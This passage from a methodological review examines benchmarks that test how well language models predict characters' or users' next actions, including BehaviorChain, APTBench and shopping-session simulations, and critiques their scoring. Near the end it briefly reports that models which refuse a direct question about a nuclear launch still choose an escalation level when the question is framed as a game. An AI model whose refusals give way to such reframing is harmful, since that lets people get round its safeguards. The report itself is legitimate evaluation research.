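Answer matching works when every right answer means the same as the reference. "Paris" and "the French capital" both match "Paris", and "Lyon" doesn't. But suppose the reference is "Leo tells Dana that the milk is sour", and a model writes that Leo pours the milk down the sink and offers to buy more. The matcher should mark the two actions as different, so the model gets no credit for a good answer.

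Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions and raised the share from science and mathematics. Few next-action questions would pass this filter. Annotators listed more than three reasonable actions, on average, for each first-person clip in NoRA.

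One remedy is to accept several reference answers. The free-response part of *TutorCaseBench* has a short list of criteria for each student, based on different things that worked, and counts a response as successful if it meets at least one. Overall success rates ranged from 31.7% to 55.8%, lower than the multiple-choice scores, and *TutorCaseBench* concludes that models are better at recognising good interventions than producing them.

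That conclusion holds for plans covering several weeks, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.7% with options and 43.3% without. On the tutor's immediate response, the part most like a next action, it scored slightly higher without options (67.0%) than with them (63.2%). Six of the other ten models also did better without options. The two formats use different numbers of questions, and free responses had an advantage because there were almost three criteria to meet on average but only one right option to pick, so the number of actions a test accepts can affect scores as much as whether it lists options.

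Veerabadran and colleagues instead gave the model judge more freedom. They gave it the reference goal and a description of the important cues in the scene, and told it not to treat the reference as the only possible answer. It then rated each generated goal as irrelevant, borderline or very relevant. To check the judge, they compared its ratings of pairs of goals with those of people who had watched the video. The judge agreed with these people 76.8% of the time, about as often as another person did (75.2%). When the researchers replaced each generated goal with the most similar listed option and marked that option, agreement fell to 67.8%.

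The models looked much weaker by the judge's ratings than by their multiple-choice scores. GPT-4.1 picked the right goal 88% of the time, but the goals it wrote without options averaged only 0.55 out of 1. The ranking of the weaker models also changed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored far higher than Llama 3.2 11B with options (72% to 43%) but lower without them (0.25 to 0.32).

A judge for the kitchen scene would need the same kind of help. The reference alone wouldn't show that pouring the milk away is sensible and handing it over isn't. The judge's prompt would also have to state that Leo smelled the milk, that Dana didn't, and that he wants her pancakes to turn out well.

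## Characters from books, chosen and generated behaviour

Judging whether someone would take a particular action requires knowing a good deal about them. Novels supply this knowledge because they describe characters at length, and they also record what the characters did next. LifeChoice and BehaviorChain both turn novels into questions about a character's next action. LifeChoice, the earlier test, only asks models to choose from a list. BehaviorChain asks them to choose each behaviour from four options and also to generate it without any.

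### One decision per character

In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built LifeChoice from 1,462 decisions in 388 books. In one question, Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* is living as a respected mayor under a new identity when a court is about to convict an innocent man who resembles him. He could keep silent, persuade the man to run away, look for a legal loophole, or go to court and reveal the truth, which is what he does in the novel.

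GPT-4 wrote the questions, using the novels and analyses by literary experts. The distractors had to be plausible for an arbitrary person, so that only knowledge of the character would rule them out. Some distractors fit what the character used to believe. For example, Michael Corleone in *The Godfather* could ask the government for help against his father's enemies, because he once trusted it. But by the time he has to decide, he has seen the police working with those enemies, and he chooses to kill.

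GPT-4 had the best score of the models, 67.95%, compared with 92.01% for people. But the people read the original text, and GPT-4 had only a short description of the character and some retrieved passages. When people had only the same material, they scored 74.78% and GPT-4 scored 68.10%. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and people therefore came from what the shortened material left out.

The options don't seem to reveal much about the correct answer. With no description and only passages found by a keyword search, GPT-4 scored 26.08%, about chance level, although irrelevant passages may also have misled it. When Xu and colleagues added the character's motive, GPT-4's best score rose to 96.87%. But the motive can contain the answer, which makes this score less impressive. For example, Valjean's motive states that he decides to turn himself in.

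### Turning a novel into a chain

*How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced BehaviorChain, a benchmark that follows each character through 10 to 20 successive behaviours. It has 15,846 behaviours by 1,001 characters, each from a different novel or biography. For every question, the model receives a profile of the character, summaries of the earlier chapters, the character's previous behaviours in the chain and a description of what has just happened.

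Language models did most of the extraction:

1. A program selects consecutive chapters from the second half of the book that mention the character often, and divides them into passages.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the character's most important behaviour in each passage and summarises what led up to it.
3. A model checks whether the behaviour is meaningless or repeats the previous one. If so, the program discards it, joins the passage to the next one and tries again.
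4. Claude rewrites the summary to remove the character's feelings and anything else that gives the behaviour away.

Ten students then flagged behaviours that were meaningless or didn't follow from the context.

The fourth step can also add a clue to the correct answer. If the behaviour mentions a detail of the setting, Claude has to move that detail into the context. In a scene from *The Great Gatsby*, the context therefore ends by mentioning a crimson carpet. In the correct answer, Gatsby stands in the centre of the crimson carpet and looks around, and none of the distractors mentions a carpet.

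### Distractors with another personality

For each behaviour, ChatGPT-4o received the context and what the character really did, and named the personality trait behind it. It then wrote three distractors, each showing what a person with a different trait would do. These distractors would suit someone else in the character's place, unlike handing over the carton, which would suit Leo himself in another situation. Picking one of these distractors suggests that the tested model has misjudged the character's temperament rather than overlooked a fact.

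At one point Tom Buchanan, whose wife Daisy is in love with Gatsby, demands to know what kind of row Gatsby is trying to cause. The correct answer is that Gatsby politely invites Tom to continue. In the wrong options, he accuses Tom of hypocrisy, changes the subject in agitation, or raises his voice and declares his love for Daisy.

The last of these fits Gatsby's character fairly well. His profile describes him as romantic and obsessive, and in the next behaviour he tells Tom that his wife doesn't love him. The prompt for writing distractors doesn't include the profile, so ChatGPT-4o had no instruction to avoid behaviour that would suit Gatsby. A model that represents his character accurately can still choose the declaration one step too early.

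The options also differ in style. Claude had to state each real behaviour without interpreting it, but ChatGPT-4o had no such rule when writing the distractors. In the Gatsby chain, the distractors often include an explanation. In one, Gatsby shrugs and looks out of the window, "showing disinterest in Daisy's suggestion". A model could learn to pick the option without an explanation. Testing a trained model on the options alone would show how often this works.

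### Counting unbroken runs

Li and colleagues report two scores. Average accuracy is the share of right answers in a chain. Chain accuracy gives extra credit for right answers in a row. For a chain of n behaviours, they define it as

chain accuracy = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where each L is the length of a sequence of consecutive right answers. If the formula counted each unbroken run only once, the top line would simply be the number of right answers, and a perfect chain of 15 would score 15/120, or 0.125. The published scores are too high for that. They fit a version in which each right answer earns as many points as there are right answers in the current run so far.

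A chain of five behaviours has a maximum of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 points. A model that misses only the third gets 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6 points, a score of 0.40. A model that misses only the fifth gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points, a score of 0.67. Both have an average accuracy of 80%. Missing only the first behaviour would also give 0.67, so chain accuracy penalises a mistake at the start no more than one at the end, even though an early mistake in a simulation could affect everything that follows.

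GPT-4o had a chain accuracy of 0.128 on fictional characters. Its average accuracy was 51.5%, and a model that had that chance of getting each of 16 behaviours right, independently of the others, would have a chain accuracy of about 0.117. GPT-4o's low chain score therefore mostly follows from its average accuracy. Li and colleagues take such low scores as a sign that models struggle to stay consistent over a long chain, but this score is weak evidence of a separate problem with consistency.

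### Choosing and writing

In the generation task, the model is given the same character, history and context but no options, and writes the behaviour itself. ChatGPT-4o then judges whether the behaviour suits the context and the character's personality. The table gives average accuracy on fictional characters, and also shows the multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing.

| Model | Choosing | Choosing, corrected | Writing |
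|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.531 | 0.375 | 0.221 |
| GPT-4o | 0.515 | 0.353 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.474 | 0.299 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.435 | 0.247 | 0.093 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.433 | 0.244 | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.403 | 0.204 | 0.230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.331 | 0.108 | 0.132 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.276 | 0.035 | 0.273 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.274 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.159 | −0.121 | 0.043 |

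Li and colleagues conclude that generating behaviour is harder for models than choosing it, and give GPT-4o's drop from 0.515 to 0.366 as an example. Correcting for guessing removes that gap entirely, so it is a poor example. The same correction shrinks DeepSeek's gap from 38 points to about 20, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 31 to 15.

For real people from biographies, GPT-4o scored higher when choosing behaviour (0.602) than when writing it (0.575), but the correction lowers the choosing score to 0.469. Producing the right behaviour can hardly be easier than recognising it in a list of four, so the two tasks must be scored by different standards.

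The ranking also changes a great deal (Kendall's τ is only 0.29). GPT-3.5 rises from eighth place to second, while DeepSeek falls from third to seventh. GPT-3.5's rise is particularly suspicious because it barely beat chance when choosing from four options. The top two models in writing come from OpenAI, as does the judge, GPT-4o, which may give higher scores to a familiar style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of judge introduces bias. Grading the same responses with another company's judge would show whether that bias explains the ranking.

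### Why Mixtral falls below 25%

Mixtral's score of 15.9% on fictional characters is too far below chance to be explained by random guessing. Even if only 2,000 of the questions were about fictional characters, the standard error for random guessing would be about one percentage point. Mixtral also scored below chance on real people, at 20.0%.

One possible cause is that many of Mixtral's replies contained no usable letter and counted as wrong. If it gave a letter on 64% of the questions and guessed at random on those, it would score 16%. Similarly, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Socio-Foundation* that some models specialised for dialogue scored zero on parts of the paper's test suite, and observed that such models can fail to follow instructions for an unfamiliar task.

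Alternatively, Mixtral may have given valid letters but tended to choose a certain kind of distractor, such as the calm or considerate reaction that a character like Gatsby wouldn't have. That would be a misjudgement of character, whereas a missing letter isn't evidence of one. Counting the unusable replies would show which explanation accounts for most of the shortfall.

### The author's continuation and the judge's approval

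The only right answer in the multiple-choice task is the behaviour the author wrote, but the judge in the generation task should accept any behaviour that suits the character and the context. Gatsby's early declaration of love could therefore be wrong in the multiple-choice task and right in the generation task.

Many of the behaviours in the novel don't follow from the character's personality. In a hotel suite, Gatsby picks up a fallen telephone book, looks at its broken string, mutters "Hum!" and tosses the book on a chair. One distractor has him glance at it and shrug. Nothing in his profile makes the real action more likely than the distractor. Li and colleagues found that every model did better on the roughly 30% of behaviours that appear in published chapter summaries. The models may have scored lower on the rest partly because nobody could predict those behaviours, though Li and colleagues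 see the lower scores as a weakness of the models.

Remembering the book can help a model choose the author's continuation. Li and colleagues replaced people's names to make this harder, but a reader who knows *The Great Gatsby* would still recognise the hotel scene. Every model whose results they split by publication date did better on older books, which are probably more common in training data. Remembering the plot helps less in the generation task, where the judge has no reason to prefer the original behaviour. Li and colleagues propose a harder set of books from 2024, which would reduce the advantage of remembering the book for models trained before then.

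The judge's standard is harder to pin down. The researchers re-examined 100 behaviours that it had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, and agreed with 81% of the acceptances and 87% of the rejections. If the same rates held for every model, the share of acceptable behaviours for a model with score s would be

0.81s + 0.13(1 − s)

Correcting for the judge's mistakes would raise GPT-4o's 0.366 only to 0.379, because its wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected behaviours nearly cancel out. DeepSeek's 0.094 would roughly double to 0.194, because the judge rejected most of its behaviours and about one rejection in eight was a mistake. That would close half the gap that remains after correcting for guessing. This is only a rough estimate, since the judge's error rates could well differ between models.

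On real people, GPT-4o's average accuracy was similar in both tasks, but its chain accuracy was 0.297 when writing behaviours and 0.188 when choosing them. The judge's approvals therefore seem to have come in longer runs than the correct choices did. Perhaps GPT-4o simulated some people much better than others, or the judge was more lenient about some of them.

A simple control would be to give the judge the author's behaviours and the distractors without saying which is which. If the judge accepted only 70% of the author's behaviours, a writing score of 70% would be as good as the author's own. If it also accepted half of the distractors, the two tasks would have different standards for what counts as a mistake.

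### A history that corrects itself

In the main multiple-choice test, when a model chooses the wrong behaviour, the history for the next question still contains the right one. If the model has Gatsby shout at Tom, the next question still begins with Gatsby politely inviting Tom to continue. Mistakes therefore cannot carry forward as they do in enactment.

That fits the results by position. In chains of 20 behaviours, average accuracy was 0.402 on the first five, 0.440 on the second five, 0.416 on the third and 0.405 on the last. The model therefore did about as well on the last five as on the first, although Li and colleagues read the decline after the tenth behaviour as a sign that simulation gets harder as the chain goes on.

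Li and colleagues separately tested what happens when mistakes stay in the history. When Llama-3.1-70B's own choices replaced the author's behaviours in the record of earlier steps, its average accuracy fell from 0.528 to 0.420. They call this a snowball effect, in which early errors make later ones more likely.

The large fall in accuracy may come from contradictions in the text the model reads rather than from errors building up. Each new context opens by restating what the character really did in the previous step, and the replacement changes the recorded behaviours but not the contexts. So the model could read that Gatsby shouted at Tom and, in the next sentence, that he politely invited Tom to continue. Such contradictions could lower accuracy even if the model was no worse at predicting Gatsby.

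If errors snowballed, the gap between the two conditions would also widen from the first behaviours to the last, but the published comparison only averages over whole chains. A contradictory history that lowered the model's score by the same 11 points at every step would produce almost the same result.

The plot doesn't respond to the model's choices either. If the model has Gatsby shout at Tom, Tom still reacts to the Gatsby of the novel. In Concordia, the game master would let Tom react to the shouting, but the answer key would then no longer apply, because the author never wrote what Gatsby does after shouting at Tom at that moment. A test with recorded answers can show that a model copes badly with its own earlier choices, but not what those choices would lead to.

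### What the character wants

BehaviorChain gives a model full credit for picking the right behaviour, even if the model gets the character's motive wrong. For example, a model might correctly pick Gatsby going to stand beside Daisy but infer that he wants to provoke Tom, when he wants to support her.

In *MOTIVEBENCH*, Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025) address this by asking about motives as well as behaviour. They find that earlier questions about everyday situations use scenes that are too simple and say little about who the person is. The scenes also state so much outright that a model can answer by matching patterns. The questions have little grounding in psychological theory, so they cover human motives unevenly.

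BehaviorChain avoids the first fault with its profiles and chapter summaries. The crimson carpet shows that it doesn't fully avoid the second.

MotiveBench has 200 scenarios with three questions each. One question gives a person's behaviour and asks for the motive, and another gives the motive and asks for the behaviour. The third gives only the situation and the person's profile and asks for both. The third question is the closest to what a simulated agent has to do, because the agent isn't given a motive.

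GPT-4o scored highest, at 80.89%. Yong and colleagues say they count a scenario only if all three answers are right, but their figures don't seem to follow this strict rule. They ran every question with six orders of the options, so under the rule the 100 scenarios with invented people would give 600 results. GPT-4o's 76.94% on these scenarios isn't possible with 600 results, since 461 right would be 76.83% and 462 would be 77.00%. It matches 1,385 right out of 1,800 single answers. If 80.89% is the share of single answers right overall, the strict score could be anywhere from 43% to 81%.

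Models tended to err by being too rational and idealistic, and telling them to reason step by step made most of them worse, with GPT-4o falling to 76.33%. Yong and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning leads models to the most logical option, while people often choose what feels natural in the situation. A model that always picks the most sensible action would therefore simulate people poorly. BehaviorChain's distractors could expose the same tendency, because many of them have Gatsby stay calm, show understanding or suggest a private talk.

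### Training on the questions

Most models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for Socio-Foundation, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to simulate individual people. It averaged 79.8% on 500 LifeChoice questions, about 12 percentage points above GPT-4's best score from 2024.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Socio-Foundation trained on other LifeChoice questions. The test questions were kept out of training, so the model couldn't memorise their answers, but it can still learn what right answers in this dataset tend to look like. LifeChoice also has almost four decisions per book on average, so the model may have trained on a different decision from the same novel as a test question.

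Its score varied little across five runs, ranging between 79.0% and 80.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues note that this measures only how repeatable the result is. The standard error from having just 500 questions is about 1.8 points, three times as large, and repeating the same questions doesn't reduce it.

Socio-Foundation's training also included BehaviorChain, and its test suite contains 100 complete chains with 1,529 behaviours, each posed as a choice between A, B, C and D. Wang and colleagues use BehaviorChain's chain accuracy as part of their measure of "trajectory coherence", the ability to stay consistent from one event to the next. This was one of the two areas that training improved most. Since the history presumably still contains the behaviours the book's author wrote, a higher chain accuracy would mean more correct choices in a row, but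 it wouldn't show that the model can stay in character after its own mistakes.

A model trained on the multiple-choice questions can also learn how the correct answers differ in style from the distractors, which would not help it write what Gatsby does next. Running the generation task before and after training would show whether the model had learned anything about people.

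## Recorded sessions, picking the next step and producing it

Computer logs record what real shoppers or working software agents did, unlike novels, where the author decides what a character does next. Researchers use these logs to test whether a model can either pick the recorded next step from a list or produce it without one.

### Testing a model before it can act

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Because pretraining is expensive, developers want to know early whether the model will make a good agent.

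Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue in *APTBench* that real agent tasks can't be used to answer this question, because base models struggle with complex instructions and tasks that take many turns. Exam-style tests aren't a good way to answer it either. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU as base models, but after post-training they differed by 30 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing faults in real software.

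Qin and colleagues instead take a successful run, show the base model the first steps and have it choose the next one. The prompt usually contains three solved examples and stops just before the answer's letter, so the model can choose an option by continuing the text.

They also chose this format because several next steps can be reasonable. An agent looking for a fact could use either of two similar search phrases, and a test that accepted only the recorded phrase would penalise a good agent. With a list, the recorded step only has to be better than the other options. When the answer can vary little, as with a one-line command, the model writes the answer itself. Qin and colleagues score these commands by exact match, so an answer is correct only if it is identical to the recorded one.

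### Turning a good step into bad ones

In one run, an agent has to find out at which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 studied. It searches for the president and finds the name Badra Gunba. The next recorded step is to search for Gunba's education. A language model then degrades this step into five distractors, following a list of possible faults. For this step, the list allows distractors such as these:

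- End the task.
- Search again for the winner of the election.
- Open an election report that says nothing about Gunba's education.
- State the right aim, but search for something that doesn't fit it.
- State the right aim, but misspell the name of the search tool.

With the recorded step, that makes six options and a chance level of 16.7%.

The first two distractors resemble the carton of sour milk, since each is right at another point in the same run. A model that picks one has probably lost track of how far the search has got. The misspelled tool name is never right, so picking it shows only that the model missed a faulty command. A single accuracy figure combines these different mistakes.

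The recorded step may not be the only good one, so the instructions for writing distractors forbid near copies of it, such as the same search in other words, and people checked the finished questions. For software repairs, Qin and colleagues use later steps from the same run as distractors. In one example, the right plan is to rerun a script that reproduces the fault, and a distractor is to check whether the changes affect other tests, which is premature but not foolish.

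Degraded copies can also reveal the original. Suppose the right plan has steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the distractors are:

- 2, 1, 3, 4 (two steps swapped)
- 1, 2, 4 (one step missing)
- 1, 2, 3, X, 4 (one step added)

Each distractor is one change away from the right plan but two changes away from the other distractors. A model can therefore pick the right plan by choosing the option most similar to the others, without any information about the plan's purpose.

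Qin and colleagues make similar changes to plans for setting up software and for researching a broad question. Each research plan has six distractors, so random guessing would score about 14%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88%, while the three smallest models scored between 14% and 20%. The shortcut evidently doesn't help every model, but an options-only test would show how much it helps the better ones.

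### Predicting later performance

The table shows scores on two tasks in which base models pick the next step and two in which they write a command.

| Base model | Pick next research step (English) | Pick next repair step | Write repair command | Write setup command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.1% | 27.2% | 17.8% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 52.7% | 27.8% | 35.6% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 81.6% | 60.9% | 28.2% | 39.8% |
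| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.0% | 58.0% | 28.6% | 42.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 52.3% | 30.3% | 40.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 85.5% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 43.2% |

Qin and colleagues compared base models' average scores on APTBench with the same models' results on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. They found a strong positive correlation, much stronger than for the general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. This is the best argument for the format, because a developer choosing between base models only needs scores that put them in roughly the right order, even if a score of 80% doesn't mean that the finished agent will succeed 80% of the time. Multiple-choice questions can produce that ranking with little compute.

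However, the evidence comes from few models. Qin and colleagues used 12 models to examine the general tests, and at most eight of them have a public base version. With eight models, a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98.

GLM-4.5 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 on SWE-bench Verified, but it averaged 40.3% on the software half of APTBench, slightly below the 41.6% of the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is largely because it scored zero on repair commands. GLM-4.5 had the highest score on setup commands, so it may have written repair commands in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Without the two repair-run tasks, its average rises to 48.1%, while Qwen's stays at 41.6%.

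Qin and colleagues found that the correlation became stronger when they left out the tasks with very long inputs, including these two. They suggest that some models handle long inputs badly, but GLM-4.5's score of zero could account for part of the improvement. Either way, the questions about the next step in a software repair, which look most like SWE-bench, made the prediction worse. The evidence therefore supports APTBench as a mixture of tasks more than it supports next-action questions on their own.

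*Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes how Tencent's Youtu Lab, which helped develop APTBench, used the test as intended during pretraining, with added questions on mathematics and tool use. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) supports the complaint about ordinary tests, finding that the link between non-agent coding tests and later agent performance is "highly inconsistent". But *PACE* (2026) proposes that carefully selected questions from ordinary tests could predict agent performance.

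*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) adapts the software around a base model so that the model can attempt whole tasks in software engineering and research. The results distinguish between base models and between stages of the same pretraining run. Multiple choice is still simpler, but it is no longer the only way to test a base model as an agent, and it may soon not be needed as a substitute for whole tasks.

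### Picking the next tap on a screen

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) applies the format to models that take visual input. Its 1,000 four-option questions come from 23 older datasets, with 200 each on screens, first-person videos, robots, games and spatial reasoning. In some of the screen questions, the model receives a goal, a screenshot and the previous actions, and picks the next action. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the wrong options for datasets that had none.

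In one candidate question, the task was to pick the next action in deleting a Lyft account. The answer key was a tap that opens the Lyft app. A distractor was to open the app drawer, the phone's list of installed apps, where the user can also open Lyft. That takes an extra step, but the question didn't specify the shortest route. Gupta and colleagues removed or repaired questions like this. Only about 22% of the candidates passed all the checks, though some failed because they were too easy or had other errors.

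The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 58.5% overall. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the screen questions, with 47.0%, and seven models scored below 25% on them. The models tested aren't the strongest of late 2026. When Gupta and colleagues sorted Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on screen questions, 78% came from failing to locate the right element. Some distractors are points only a few pixels from the correct button, so a model can work out what to do next and still pick the wrong option.

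On the two datasets where the task is to give the next action on a phone, the average performance of five models fell by about 10% without the previous actions, so the models did use the recorded steps.

Gupta and colleagues also compared AgentVQA with SpatialWorld, a test in which models act in simulated environments. Across 12 models, the ranking on AgentVQA's spatial reasoning questions had a correlation of 0.895 with the ranking on SpatialWorld. AgentVQA's other groups of questions predicted the SpatialWorld results less well. This is good evidence that a fixed test can rank models much as an interactive one does. But the spatial questions are mostly about where things are, so the result doesn't show that picking the next tap predicts success at using a phone.

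### Producing what a customer did next

Lists of options work best when the aim is to find a good step, but a simulation of people has to produce the step a particular person would take, even a poor one. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* with 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, which contain 230,965 actions by 3,526 customers who had opted into a trial feature.

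At each step after the first, the model receives the current page as simplified code, along with the earlier pages and actions. It also receives a reason for each earlier action, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented because the log contains none. The model then writes its own reason and one of three actions in a fixed format:

- `click`, with the name of a link or button;
- `type_and_submit`, with the name of a text field and the words to enter;
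- `terminate`, which closes the browser.

There is no list of complete actions to choose from. An exact match requires the right type of action, the right button or field, and the right words. Lu and colleagues calculate accuracy within each session and then average over sessions, so that long sessions don't count more than short ones.

They tested models with instructions alone, then fine-tuned some small ones (trained them further) on sessions that were not in the test. The outcome score is for the final action, when the customer either buys or leaves.

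| Model | Next action, exact match | Outcome (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, instructions only | 11.69% | 18.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 11.86% | 20.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and reasons | 17.26% | 33.86% |

Fine-tuning made a small model better than much larger ones. The same happened on a separate dataset of 51 shoppers, where fine-tuning with reasons raised Qwen's exact-match rate from 4.10% to 35.14%. GPT-4.1, given only instructions, reached 21.28%.

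A program that closed the browser at every step would average at least 14% on this test, if the test sessions resemble the full dataset and buyers' sessions are about as long as other people's. Customers left without buying in 86% of sessions. The average session has 7.2 actions, and the test covers all but the first, so the program would be right about once in six attempts in those sessions. Its score would be better than that of any model with instructions alone and only about three points below that of the best fine-tuned model. Accuracy for each type of action would show how much of the improvement came from learning to close the browser.

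The outcome score needs a baseline too. F1 combines precision P, the share of predicted purchases that were real, with recall R, the share of real purchases that the model predicted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Always predicting a purchase gives a precision of 13.9% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 24.4%. That F1 also beats every model given only instructions, assuming the reported score is for purchases, as Lu and colleagues imply. The fine-tuned Qwen did better, at 33.86%, but still predicted purchases poorly.

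The models were particularly bad at ending the session. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 often kept browsing or bought something at points where the customer had left. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to complete tasks, which in a shop means buying. A question with only "buy" and "leave" as options could not have recorded the continued browsing.

### What each format misses

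One customer searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". The fine-tuned Qwen produced the same second search. Claude clicked on a gift card in the results, which many customers might have done. Under exact match, this counts as an error, and so would a search for "disney gift cards".

Exact match can even penalise a realistic simulation. Suppose that at a certain point 35% of customers open the first product, 25% change their search, 20% apply a particular filter and 20% leave. A model that always opens the first product matches 35% of them. A model that draws its actions in exactly the customers' proportions matches

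0.35² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.265

or 26.5%. The second model is the better simulation of a crowd, but it gets the lower score. Neither can get near 100%, since no model could exceed 35% without knowing more about the individual customer.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that exact match is strict and that even the same person might not repeat a typo or a stray click. They suggest partial credit for searches with the same meaning and more weight for important decisions such as purchases. The models also lacked the product pictures that customers saw, which may have made some choices impossible to predict.

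Exact match counts every action except the recorded one as wrong, even a search that differs only in wording. A multiple-choice version would avoid the wording problem. If "search for disney gift card" were option B, a model that would have written "disney gift cards" could pick it and get credit. But the model could choose only from the listed actions. If the other options were two filters and a link to the next page, Claude could no longer click on the gift card. It might pick B as well, and the results would not show its tendency to go straight for a product.

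A recorded choice may be only one of several that work. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person using a desktop computer, with separate modules for tasks such as noticing, remembering and choosing an action. In a small part of the study, 82 recorded decisions came with a list of other workable actions. COGENT chose a workable action in 50 cases but matched the person's action in only 16 of them, so exact match would have rejected the other 34.

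### Matching the mix but not the moment

Researchers can also compare how often people and models use each type of action, without matching individual steps. In this invented example, a model predicts eight actions by one shopper. Each prediction starts from the shopper's recorded history rather than the model's earlier predictions, as in BehaviorChain's main test.

| Step | Shopper | Model |
|---|---|---|
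| 1 | Search | Click |
| 2 | Click | Search |
| 3 | Search | Click |
| 4 | Click | Search |
| 5 | Search | Click |
| 6 | Click | Search |
| 7 | Filter | Filter |
| 8 | Leave | Leave |

The model gets only two of the eight steps right, or 25%, because it clicks whenever the shopper searches and searches whenever the shopper clicks. Drawing actions at random in the shopper's proportions would get 31% right on average. A chart of frequencies would still make the model look like a perfect simulation, because both columns contain three searches, three clicks, one filter and one exit.

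Chi and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on 1,208 recorded human actions from 100 desktop tasks. They counted a click as an exact match if it fell anywhere within a target region. COGENT matched 59.8% of the actions, while its underlying model, GPT-5.4, matched 53.7% when only prompted to act like a user. COGENT's mix of action types was also closer to people's.

COGENT normally draws candidate actions from several sources, including the controls it detects on the screen and exploratory guesses. In a further experiment, it could consider only the controls, and its exact agreement fell from 57.32% to 53.11%. The distance between its mix of action types and people's went from 0.056 to 0.049, on a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (nothing in common), but this change was not statistically significant.

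Most of the accuracy COGENT lost with a shorter list of candidates came from invalid outputs, which became more common by about seven percentage points. Where neither version produced an invalid output, their exact agreement was almost identical, which suggests that the shorter list did little to worsen COGENT's choice of actions. Invalid outputs count as wrong in the accuracy score but are left out of the frequencies, which helps explain why accuracy changed and the frequencies did not.

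A different edit gives a clearer example. When Chi and colleagues stopped COGENT from assessing whether its previous action had worked, exact agreement fell to 53.63%, while the distance between the mixes stayed at 0.056. The loss of agreement remained after they excluded technical errors. But nearly half of the lost matches (106 of 223) concerned the decision to stop, which the frequency measure leaves out. A comparison of frequencies can therefore miss a change in when a simulated user gives up, just as it misses the swapped steps in the invented example.

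Agreement between people is a more realistic target than 100%. On 43 Windows tasks, Chi and colleagues let the agents act for themselves and compared their sequences of action types with those of people. The average distance was 0.51 between COGENT and a person, and 0.34 between two people doing the same task. COGENT resembled people less than they resembled each other, but even a perfect simulation would not have reached zero.

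Which measure matters depends on what the simulation is for. Lu and colleagues think shopping agents may already be useful for simulating website traffic, but not for A/B tests, which show different customers different versions of a page. However, an A/B test only requires the frequency of each simulated action to change between versions as it does for real customers, so each simulated customer doesn't have to match a real one. Recordings of people using only one version can't be used to test whether the frequencies change in the same way.

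## Simulations that offer agents a fixed list of actions

A shopper on a website can use only the links, buttons and text fields on the page. If a researcher gives a simulated shopper the complete list of these, the list is part of the simulated world, because real shoppers have the same options. Leo has no such list in his kitchen, so when a researcher gives him four options, the list exists only to make his behaviour easy to record.

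Games are the clearest case of a fixed list that matches the options an agent actually has. In *DungeonBench* (2026), a test of tactics in Dungeons & Dragons combat, the game engine works out every legal move and the model has to name one, so the list excludes no legal move.

A fixed list can exclude much of what an agent might otherwise do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two invented countries compete for a resource by choosing a pressure level from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine models in the study choose a level when the decision is a move in an academic game. The game framing may affect their willingness to choose as much as the list does. A real adviser could refuse, resign or suggest something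 that isn't on the scale, but a count of chosen levels can't include those responses.

### Seven things to do on a social network

Social networks suit this kind of simulation well because they offer users a short list of actions. In *Should LLM Agents Decide in Social Simulations?*, Buitrago López, Pastor-Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente (2026) simulated a network of 1,000 users who could read, like, share, reply, post, follow or unfollow. They tested whether a language model would choose these actions as often as they intended.

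The standard was a Markov model, a table of probabilities for a user's next action given the last one. Each of the four types of user had its own table: passive users, who made up more than half of the total, socialisers, debaters and advanced users. A simple program can run the whole simulation by drawing each action from the table for that user's type.

Buitrago López and colleagues then had three open language models choose the actions instead, with three prompts. The base prompt described the user, the situation and the available actions. The guided prompt added advice about how people behave online, for example that they usually read before they react. The probabilistic prompt gave the model the probabilities for that decision, such as 55% for reading and 20% for liking, and told it to rely on them strongly without always choosing the most likely action.

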